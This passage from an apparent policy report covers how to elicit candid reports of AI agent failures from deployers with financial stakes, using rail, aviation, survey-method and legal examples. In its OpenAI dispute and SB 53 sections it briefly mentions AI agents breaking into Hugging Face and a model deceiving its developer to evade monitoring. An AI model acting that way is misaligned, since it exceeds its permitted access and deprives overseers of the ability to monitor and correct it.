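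That argument is fairly strong for the directors but weaker for people below them. Some managers' personal objectives included accident targets, which could affect their performance rating and thus their bonus. One interviewee at a contractor said a single reportable accident cut the company's bonus by 10% to 15%. RSSB acknowledged an indirect link between accident figures and bonuses at Network Rail but did not believe it was a significant cause of the under-reporting. In its press release, Network Rail (2011) went further and welcomed a "clear conclusion" that there was no link with executive bonuses.

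A league table put more direct pressure on the maintenance units. In 2009/10, a unit lost 50 points for a lost-time injury. If the injury also broke a run of 365 days without a reportable accident, an average unit of 430 staff could lose another 4,300 points. The ten lowest units had to explain themselves to a director. Front-line staff told RSSB that the league table alone would not have stopped them reporting an injury, but unit managers said they felt under significant pressure. An elicitor who asks only about money could miss incentives like these.

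### When more reports mean a safer place

After Network Rail explained the reporting rules again in 2010, the share of recorded minor injuries that were serious enough to report to the regulator rose from 3.8% to 10.2%. In about five and a half months, staff and contractors recorded 801 minor injuries, of which 82 were reportable. In the same months of the previous year, they had recorded 835, of which 32 were reportable. Someone who saw only the reportable injuries would have thought that the railway had become much more dangerous.

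We can't tell from the increase how much of the earlier shortfall was deliberate. RSSB concluded that most of it was, but some managers had misunderstood the rules, for example by not counting people who returned on light duties. A briefing would have corrected such misunderstandings, but it would also have warned anyone hiding injuries that the regulator was now watching.

Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, found a similar pattern in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurse managers were rated better leaders had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. A researcher who did not know the error rates then observed the units and found that staff discussed mistakes openly in some and hid them in others.

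Edmondson argued that good leadership made people more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, but this one fits what happened at Network Rail. Suppose one ward makes 40 errors and reports ten, while another makes 25 and reports 20. The second ward is safer, but its reports make it look twice as dangerous. It can also learn from twice as many errors.

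This makes a high count from a deployer hard to interpret. A bank that reports 72 mistakes may have a bad agent, good monitoring or high trust in the elicitor. Punishing the bank for the number would discourage the reports a regulator needs. One measure in Network Rail's 2008/09 league table avoided this problem. When a train nearly hit someone, a unit gained 100 points if its own staff reported it and lost 50 if only the driver did. A unit therefore scored better by reporting a near miss than by staying silent.

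### OpenAI and the researchers who spoke to outside evaluators

A dispute at OpenAI shows how people can become afraid to talk even to an evaluator they trust. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July.

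OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In its full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gave few details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

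Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

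The Wall Street Journal later reported more details, which two other outlets summarised. According to IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*, OpenAI's security team suspected the three of leaking details of a model's design to an outside researcher. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found conversations with disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI said the use of Signal was not the reason for the dismissals, but Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* gives it as the reason for dismissing Korbak and Balesni. The outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, denied receiving any sensitive information from them.

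OpenAI also accused Wang of repeatedly accessing an executive's email account. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it herself. A company may have good reasons to enforce rules about confidential information, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI enforced them fairly.

The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI disputed his description. But if staff can't tell which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal, the cautious choice is to avoid all such conversations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may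 work with outside safety organisations.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked for a developer, but a deployer's staff could face the same difficulty. The bank's head of payments might trust an evaluator completely and still worry that the bank would learn of the conversation, or that the developer would accuse the bank of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Because an evaluator can't guarantee how an employer will react, respondents may need legal protection or real anonymity as well as the evaluator's promise to keep their answers to itself.

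In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators that let them talk to its researchers and engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

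## Getting candid answers: protection, noise, payment and legal duty

An elicitor can make candour safer by protecting respondents or adding noise to their answers, and can reward it with a payment. Legislators can go further and make it illegal to stay silent. Protection, noise and payment mainly affect the last stage of a judgement, when the head of payments decides how much to say. A legal duty can also affect what the bank notices, if it requires the bank to keep a log.

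### Protection: the Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots who make a mistake often learn something that could prevent an accident, but telling the regulator could cost them their licence. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and decided within months that someone else should receive the reports. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

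1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else sends NASA a description of what happened. A separate strip on the form identifies the sender.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities without removing any names.
3. For all other reports, NASA can contact the sender with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it, without keeping a copy.
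4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, warns the FAA of urgent hazards and publishes its findings.

The FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it. But it will not fine or suspend a pilot who can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days, as long as the violation was accidental, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first on record in five years. The immunity was once broader, and the FAA came to believe the broader version prevented proper enforcement.

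A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may not know whether a controller noticed. Filing a report takes little effort and protects the pilot if one did. The immunity therefore rewards prompt reporting, whatever the report contains.

Public databases of AI incidents offer nothing similar. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of the main ones and found that neither gave people an incentive to report. By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in one of the two, the AI Incident Database. These databases rely on volunteers and news coverage, and a payment that a bank clerk blocked in time will rarely make the news.

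An independent body like NASA could run a similar scheme for deployers, but immunity like the FAA's would be harder to offer. The FAA could offer pilots immunity because it imposed the penalties they feared. A cloud company that part-owns a developer may worry more about its contracts and the value of its stake, and no regulator can protect it from those losses. The developer would at least have to promise not to sue deployers or cut off their access for reporting a fault.

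Protecting people who report problems also doesn't make it possible to calculate a failure rate. Voluntary reports are good evidence of what can go wrong, but nobody knows how many people saw the same problem and didn't report it.

### Why anonymity fails in a small group

Anonymity is easier to provide for pilots than for AI deployers because there are so many pilots. Suppose only five cloud companies resell a developer's model, and an anonymous report mentions a fault at a German hospital. The developer could identify the reporter if only one of the five has such a customer, or by searching its own support requests for the same fault.

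Averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose the five companies put the risk of a serious failure at 4% on average. The next year one company drops out, the others repeat their answers, and the average falls to 3%. Anyone can work out that the missing company said 8%, because 5 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 8.

With so few respondents, an elicitor can usually offer only confidentiality, which means knowing who said what and keeping it secret. Hackers, courts or careless staff can still expose the names. NASA's practice of returning the strip with the sender's name is safer, because NASA can't reveal a name it no longer has, but it also means nobody can ask the sender a question a year later. An elicitor can also withhold averages for small groups, or wait until the developer has fixed a fault before describing it.

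### Randomised response

In a survey of many people, the elicitor can protect each respondent by adding random noise to the answers. This method is called randomised response, and the statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965. Suppose a bank's clerks often correct the agent's payments without logging the corrections, and an elicitor wants to know how many did so last month. In one version of the method, each clerk secretly rolls a die. A clerk who rolls a one says "yes", a clerk who rolls a six says "no", and everyone else tells the truth. A "yes" doesn't prove that a clerk made unlogged corrections, because the clerk may have rolled a one.

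The elicitor can still estimate the true share, p. One sixth of the clerks say "yes" because of the die, and two thirds answer truthfully, so:

share who say "yes" = 1/6 + (2/3)p

If 30% say "yes", p is (0.30 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 20%.

The protection is only partial. Of 100 clerks, 20 have made unlogged corrections. About 17 of them say "yes", as do about 13 of the other 80. Someone who sees a clerk's "yes" could therefore put the chance that the clerk has made unlogged corrections at 56%, up from 20%.

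The noise also makes the estimate much less precise. With 30 respondents, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) ÷ (2/3), or about 13 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 45%. Honest answers to a direct question would have a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing the error to 3 points with the die would take 525 clerks. A large bank may employ that many, but no panel of cloud companies will be that large.

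*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) also cites evidence that respondents often give the safer answer even when the die roll requires the other one. If every clerk who rolled a one said "no" instead of "yes", only 13% would say "yes", and the formula would give an impossible estimate of −5%. The problem can get worse when an organisation repeats the survey, because once staff realise that few people follow the die, a "yes" looks like a real admission and even fewer people dare to give one.

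Indirect methods can also produce false positives. In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) tested a variant called the crosswise model. Respondents see a sensitive question and a harmless one, and say only whether their two answers are the same. The researchers included questions that almost everyone would truthfully answer "no", such as whether they had ever received a donated organ. The method still estimated that a noticeable share of people had received one.

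Careless answers are one possible cause. With the die, if no clerk had made an unlogged correction but a tenth of them answered at random, the formula would still give an estimate of 5%. So a method that yields more admissions doesn't always get more honest answers, especially when the true rate is low.

### Garbling in a garment factory

Garbling adds the noise after the respondent has answered, so it doesn't rely on respondents to follow instructions. In the version Boudreau and colleagues tested, software records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If 28% of the recorded answers are "yes", the estimated share of respondents who actually answered "yes" is (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 10%.

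The researchers worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that wanted to know how supervisors treated its workers. In an earlier survey of the country's garment workers, 20% said they had seen physical harassment but only 1% said they had experienced it. Several people can witness one incident, but the gap still suggests that victims were keeping quiet.

Interviewers tried to phone 3,578 workers outside working hours and surveyed 2,245 of them. They asked whether the worker's direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to be asked directly or with garbling. Workers in the garbling group heard that the system would record every "yes" and would sometimes record a "no" as a "yes", so they would never be the only one with a "yes" on record.

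| Type of harassment | Reported under the ordinary method | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

These figures account for the answers that the software changed. Two other precautions had much less effect, and neither significantly increased reporting. Some interviewers first chatted with workers about family and hobbies to build trust, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Leaving out the team questions may have helped little because the manufacturer had supplied the workers' phone numbers, so the interviewers already knew who they were calling.

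The experiment randomly assigned workers to methods, so it is strong evidence that garbling can encourage people to report. It is less clear why garbling worked, because the script also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem. Boudreau and colleagues note that some may have responded to that reassurance without understanding the noise. Their model also assumes that nobody falsely accuses a supervisor.

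Garbling requires more trust in the elicitor than rolling a die does, because the interviewer hears the real answer and workers have to believe that the software will change some of the other answers. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure for entering answers, so the researchers had to discard all 101 of their interviews.

A bank could use the same method to estimate how many of its clerks correct the agent without logging it, but the method would be nearly useless for a panel of five cloud companies. If one of the five had a fault to report and the software had a 20% chance of changing each of the other four answers from "no" to "yes", the estimate would be one company with a standard error of one company. A company might also object to a record of a fault it never reported. Because a recorded "yes" may be false, a regulator couldn't use it to start an investigation or ask for details.

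An information escrow suits a small group better. Each company gives its report to a third party, who releases it only after a second company has reported the same fault, so no company has to speak first. Boudreau and colleagues think escrows would help little when victims are isolated. In their data, only 8% of teams with a sexually harassed worker had more than one. Companies that run the same model are more likely to meet the same fault. But if one company noticed a fault before the others, an escrow would still hold back its warning.

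### Payment: the Bayesian truth serum

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to compare with the answer, so it can't reward a clerk for honesty about corrections that nobody logged. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a payment that doesn't need one. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The simplest version of the score is:

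score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here k is the respondent's answer, xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and pⱼ is the respondent's own prediction. The term before the plus sign is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than people predicted. The sum after it is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

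Suppose 30 of 100 clerks admit to making unlogged corrections, and each of them predicts that 30% of clerks will admit it. The other 70 deny it, and each predicts 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 18.5% for "yes" and 80.2% for "no". If each point is worth $1,000, a clerk who said "yes" earns $485 and one who said "no" loses $208. The elicitor can add a fixed fee for every clerk so that none of them has to pay.

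The method works because people tend to think their own experience is fairly common. A clerk who made unlogged corrections expects 30% of colleagues to say "yes" but knows that many of them will predict less, so the clerk expects "yes" to be more common than predicted and to earn a bonus. A clerk who made none expects only 15% to say "yes" and knows that some colleagues will predict more, so "no" looks like the better answer. Prelec proved that if the sample is large enough and respondents start from the same background beliefs, no one expects to gain by lying while everyone else is honest.

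John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They asked academic psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten dubious practices, and 2,155 responded. They promised one group that more truthful answers, as scored with the truth serum, would increase the donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. For the other group, the donation didn't depend on the answers. The table shows four of the ten practices.

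| Practice | Admitted it without the incentive | Admitted it with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything the study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected result as one they had predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after finding the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive increased admissions more for practices that the psychologists considered harder to defend, which people have the most reason to lie about. But most respondents probably accepted the claim that the scoring rewarded honesty without verifying it, so the claim alone may have produced some of the effect. The comparison also assumes that the extra admissions are true.

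The truth serum works poorly when respondents share a stake in the result. In this version, the scores always add up to zero. If all 100 clerks agree to say "no" and to predict that 99% will say "no", everyone scores zero, which is also the average score when everyone is honest. The group therefore loses nothing by lying together, and even a small shared interest in good news makes lying worthwhile.

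A clerk can also lie without coordinating with others. In the example, a clerk who made unlogged corrections but denied it would lose about $136 instead of earning $485. A clerk who feared that telling the truth would cost them more than that $621 difference would still lie. No realistic payment would be large enough to outweigh the billions a cloud company could have at stake, and five companies would be too few for the method.

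The truth serum, like a scoring rule, can't correct a sincere mistake. If the clerks think that changing a payee's name doesn't count as a correction, they will say "no" and the formula will score that answer as honest.

### What EU law requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes deployers from providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name. Providers have the main duty to report. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other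 cases.

Article 26 gives deployers of high-risk systems three related duties:

- They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using it.
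- If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, and then the authority. If they can't reach the provider, they take over its duty to report.

Keeping logs improves a deployer's knowledge more than the other duties do. The rule that deployers tell the provider first makes sense when the provider can repair the system for everyone. But if the deployer also owns part of the provider, the two companies could agree on their account before the authority hears anything.

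The EU postponed these rules shortly before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that late technical standards and slow preparations in member states made compliance harder than expected.

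The starting date for Article 73 is less clear. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it as 2 August 2026, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems now start later. Providers may therefore have to file few or no reports under it before December 2027.

The European Commission has published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The guidance is meant to help deployers as well as providers, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Since the July 2026 amendments, providers must report directly to the EU's AI Office if it alone supervises their systems (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*).

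Many deployers will have no duty to report under the Act. An AI system that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan is high-risk, but an agent that pays invoices probably isn't. The bank may still have to report a major failure under financial rules.

A duty also works only if breaking it is likely to cost more than obeying it. Under the Act, breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If reporting an incident would cost a deployer €3 million and being caught hiding it would bring a €15 million fine, reporting saves money only if the authority has more than a 20% chance of finding out. Employers on Britain's railways had a legal duty to report injuries, and many still didn't. A duty to report known problems can also discourage a company from looking for them.

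### What US states require

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, places its duty to report on developers. A developer of frontier models, the most capable kind, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody has been harmed.

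New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition and also applies to developers. A bank or cloud company that only deploys a model has no duty to report under either law, although members of the public can report incidents to California voluntarily. A cloud company that also builds frontier models has to report on its own models but not on its partner's.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after release. SB 53, which California passed a few months later, protects certain employees of frontier developers who raise safety concerns. The bank's head of payments works for a deployer, so would need protection under another law.

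Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that gave deployers a duty of care. As passed, it required them to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a high-risk system had caused discrimination. The state later postponed the law. The reporting duty was also narrow and would not have covered, for example, an agent that paid the wrong supplier.

### Near misses and other gaps

Sidhu and colleagues compared the official and independent frameworks for handling AI incidents and found that they define incidents differently. The EU's definition covers mainly harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses. The bank's 30 blocked payments would not count as incidents, although they are the bank's best evidence about the risk. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this.

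The frameworks also don't specify how to count repeated failures. If one fault caused all 30 bad payments, one bank might report a single incident and another might report 30. The difference between their totals would reflect their counting rules more than their agents' behaviour.

Signs of trouble are spread across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use the model, so no single company sees them all. Monitoring software also misses many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. So the clerks' willingness to speak up would matter even if the bank had excellent monitoring software.

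Deployers may not know where to send a report. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety policies of 11 developers, and only six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. The companies may have channels that they don't publicise.

A better form could easily narrow some of these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each item as known, estimated or unknown, and send a short first report, then updates. The bank could then report a suspicious payment on the day it happened without claiming to know the cause. Respondents with a stake in the answer would also find it harder to present a hopeful guess as fact.

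*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US legally require companies to disclose severe AI incidents and let them report others to a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on the aviation system. The group behind the proposal includes several insurers, who would benefit from the data. The division is still sensible, because severe incidents are too important for disclosure to depend on a company's goodwill, and near misses are too numerous and too easy to hide for a legal duty to work well on its own.

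The boundary between the two would need careful definition. On Britain's railways, the injuries that went unreported were those just serious enough to count against a contractor. If companies had to disclose only "severe" incidents, a company with shares in the developer could persuade itself that an unauthorised payment wasn't severe. A fixed threshold, such as any unauthorised payment above $10,000, would leave less room for argument.

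## Detecting bias in the answers and correcting for it

Protection, payment and legal duties do little to correct the bias of people who sincerely believe a figure that suits them. An elicitor therefore also has to check the answers for bias by comparing them with known facts, the deployer's conduct, or the answers of people who have no stake.

### Calibration questions and Cooke's classical model

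A calibration question has an answer that the elicitor knows, or will soon know, but the respondent doesn't. For example, an elicitor could ask the head of payments how many of the agent's payments the clerks will block next month, and check the log afterwards. The best-known method that uses such questions is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed in 1988.

In the method that Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*, the expert gives a low figure, a median and a high figure for each question. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. About one true value in ten should therefore fall outside the range. If three out of ten do, the expert may just have been unlucky, since three or more misses would happen 7% of the time with accurate ranges. The chance is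 1% for four or more misses and 0.2% for five or more.

The calibration score uses the median as well. The three figures divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If pₖ is the expected share for interval k, sₖ is the actual share and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates:

2N Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would get a result at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83 (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). That score requires one true value in each outer interval and four in each inner one.

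Suppose the head of payments answers ten questions about the agent's faults. No true value falls below the low figure, one falls between the low figure and the median, five fall between the median and the high figure, and four fall above the high figure. The formula gives 14.7, which corresponds to a score of 0.002. But someone who overestimated the faults just as badly would get the same score, so an elicitor who suspects a commercial interest has to check the direction of the errors. Nine of the ten true values are above the median. If the answers were unbiased and the questions independent, at least nine would be above it only about 1% of the time.

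A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst chooses a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers, works out the share rₖ of it that each interval covers, and calculates Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ). On a background of 0 to 100 faults, an expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, and one who answers 5, 30 and 80 scores 0.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. Colson and Cooke note that information scores usually vary by a factor of about three within a study, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

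One study asked nine experts how much invasive species had cost the Great Lakes region. The experts also answered 13 calibration questions, such as how much fish commercial boats had landed in 2006, before official reports gave the answers. Their calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and only two experts received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine experts were weighted equally. The median estimates of the damage were similar either way, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

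Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which only 87 of 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05 and about a third scored below 0.0001. A low score from someone who owns part of the developer is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the shares caused it.

There is some evidence that the weights improve estimates. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that they did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 earlier studies, but notes that the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. In a later test on questions that had not been used to set the weights, they did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies.

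The original advice was to ask eight to ten calibration questions, whereas Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a typical workshop. Neither number is enough to distinguish people whose calibration is similar. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A bank's staff might answer 15 or 20 questions, which can reveal only a large bias.

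Questions about the same system also provide less evidence of an expert's calibration than the same number of independent questions. If ten questions all concern one agent, a single unexpected update could make every answer too low, even from a well-calibrated expert. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that, in simulations with such related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

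### Honest answers to harmless questions

Cooke's model assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depend on each other.

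A stake is another reason for doubt. The head of payments gains nothing by misstating how many invoices the bank will pay next month, and a good score on that question would give more weight to the same person's answer about safety. A shrewd investor would therefore answer the calibration questions as well as possible and distort only the safety answer, which affects the value of the shares.

A calibration score cannot show whether an expert lied or made a sincere mistake. An elicitor can compare the expert's judgement with reality, but, as Colson and Cooke acknowledge, nobody can check whether it matches what the expert believes, because the only way to learn the belief is to ask.

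Some of the calibration questions should therefore cover topics on which bad news would hurt the developer. An elicitor could ask ten neutral questions, on topics such as payment volumes and staff hours, and ten about the agent's faults. Suppose a part-owner's staff guess too low on five of the neutral questions and nine of the questions about faults. The stake may have biased their answers, but faults may also be harder to predict. If ordinary customers guess too low on five neutral questions and six about faults, difficulty explains only a small part of the difference in the part-owner's results.

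This comparison can still miss some bias. Calibration questions have to be about frequent events, because the elicitor needs the answers soon. Someone could answer those truthfully and still understate the chance of a rare disaster, and nobody could check that estimate.

### Comparing the answers with records and conduct

When an answer is about the past, the elicitor can check it against the log, but the log may be incomplete too. A better check is to draw a random sample of the agent's payments and trace each one, which would also reveal corrections that nobody logged. Suppose the bank says that clerks correct 1% of payments, and an inspector finds 12 corrections in a sample of 200. The true rate is then probably between 3% and 10%, so the bank's figure is almost certainly too low.

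When the judgement is a forecast, the bank's spending on protection may show what it really expects. Suppose the bank reports a 1% annual chance of an unauthorised payment, but pays $40,000 a year for insurance that would pay out $1 million if one happened. At 1%, the expected payout is only $10,000 a year. The bank may still be reporting honestly, because people buy insurance to avoid large losses and accept that it costs more than it pays out on average. The elicitor can allow for this by checking the bank's other policies. If the bank usually pays about 1.5 times the expected payout, a $40,000 premium implies a risk of about 2.7%.

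Contracts can provide similar evidence. A reseller might describe a model as safe while refusing to cover any losses it causes. Lawyers routinely include such exclusions in many contracts, so it is useful to compare the terms with those the reseller offers on its other products. Limits on what an AI agent may do are also informative. If a bank lets clerks approve payments of up to $5,000 but lets its agent approve only $500, it probably doesn't consider the agent as reliable as a clerk.

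The rail regulator noticed that Network Rail was under-reporting injuries because the ratio of minor to serious injuries had fallen, and elicitors could apply the same test to AI incidents. Suppose most banks record about 25 blocked payments for every bad payment that goes through, but one bank records six blocked payments and two that went through. At the usual ratio, it would have recorded about 50 blocked payments. Its controls may be weak, or its clerks may not be logging what they block.

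With only two serious incidents, chance could explain much of the difference. A count of two is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.2 to 7, so this bank's true ratio could be anywhere from one to 25. The test works better for a group of deployers, such as all those that own shares in the developer. It fails if a deployer hides serious incidents as readily as minor ones.

### Experiments that change only the stake

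In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of a situation, and the researchers randomly vary one detail. Suppose 200 risk officers read the same six-month log of a payment agent and the same promise of a repair. Half read that their employer is a customer of the developer, and the other half read that it also owns 5% of the developer. Everyone then estimates the chance of an unauthorised payment in the next year. Because the officers are randomly assigned and both groups read the same facts about the agent, any difference between their average estimates beyond what chance would produce comes from the ownership stake.

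The description has to state what the employer knows. Otherwise, readers may assume that a part-owner has inside information or that a developer with large investors can afford better engineers. Either assumption could change an honest estimate. Each person should see only one version, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose of the experiment.

If individual answers typically vary by 15 percentage points, 200 people are enough to detect a difference of about six points reliably. Detecting a difference of two points would take nearly 1,800 people. Researchers could also vary whether answers stay confidential or go to the developer, to see whether having a stake affects answers less when they are confidential.

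Imaginary shares are a weak substitute for real ones, so the effect could be much larger in practice. But the students and others who played buyers' and sellers' agents in the earlier valuation experiment had little real money at stake, and their valuations still differed greatly. A vignette experiment with real risk officers would be a cheap way to get a first measurement of the effect among AI deployers.

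### Why two averages can't separate interest from knowledge

Outside an experiment, an analyst has to work with the answers that real deployers give. A simple model of an answer is:

report = true value + role effect + trust effect + error

A role changes both what people know and what they want, so the role effect has two parts. Suppose customers put the risk at 5% on average and part-owners put it at 3%. The table shows five explanations for the gap of two percentage points.

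| Explanation | Difference in true risk | Knowledge | Interest | Trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-owners play down the risk | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| They know about a repair that customers haven't heard of | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| They use the system more safely | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| They know about extra faults but play them down | 0 | +2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| They trust the developer more | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

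The two averages provide only one number, the gap between them, but the model has four unknowns. Surveying more respondents would make the estimate of the gap more precise without showing which explanation is right. The energy studies had the same difficulty because, as Nemet and colleagues note, industry experts probably see different information from academics.

An elicitor could isolate the effect of knowledge by giving some customers the technical briefing that part-owners receive. Suppose briefed customers then put the risk at 7%, compared with 5% for the others. Knowledge has raised the estimate by two percentage points, so interest must have lowered the part-owners' estimate by four, as long as part-owners and customers face the same risk and trust the developer equally. The elicitor can test the first condition with inspections and the second with a separate question about trust,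 asked beforehand.

A change in a deployer's financial stake can also help reveal bias. If a company sells its shares in the developer, its engineers still have the same knowledge of the system, so a jump in their risk estimates would suggest that the shares had influenced their earlier answers. But the company may have sold because it had lost confidence in the developer, which would also raise the estimates.

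With enough cases and a measure of the truth, researchers can separate knowledge from bias statistically. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) did this for scientists who review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers know the most about research close to their own, but may also favour it. Li matched almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and measured each application's quality by citations to the work it had proposed. This was possible even for rejected applications, because applicants had often nearly finished the work before applying.

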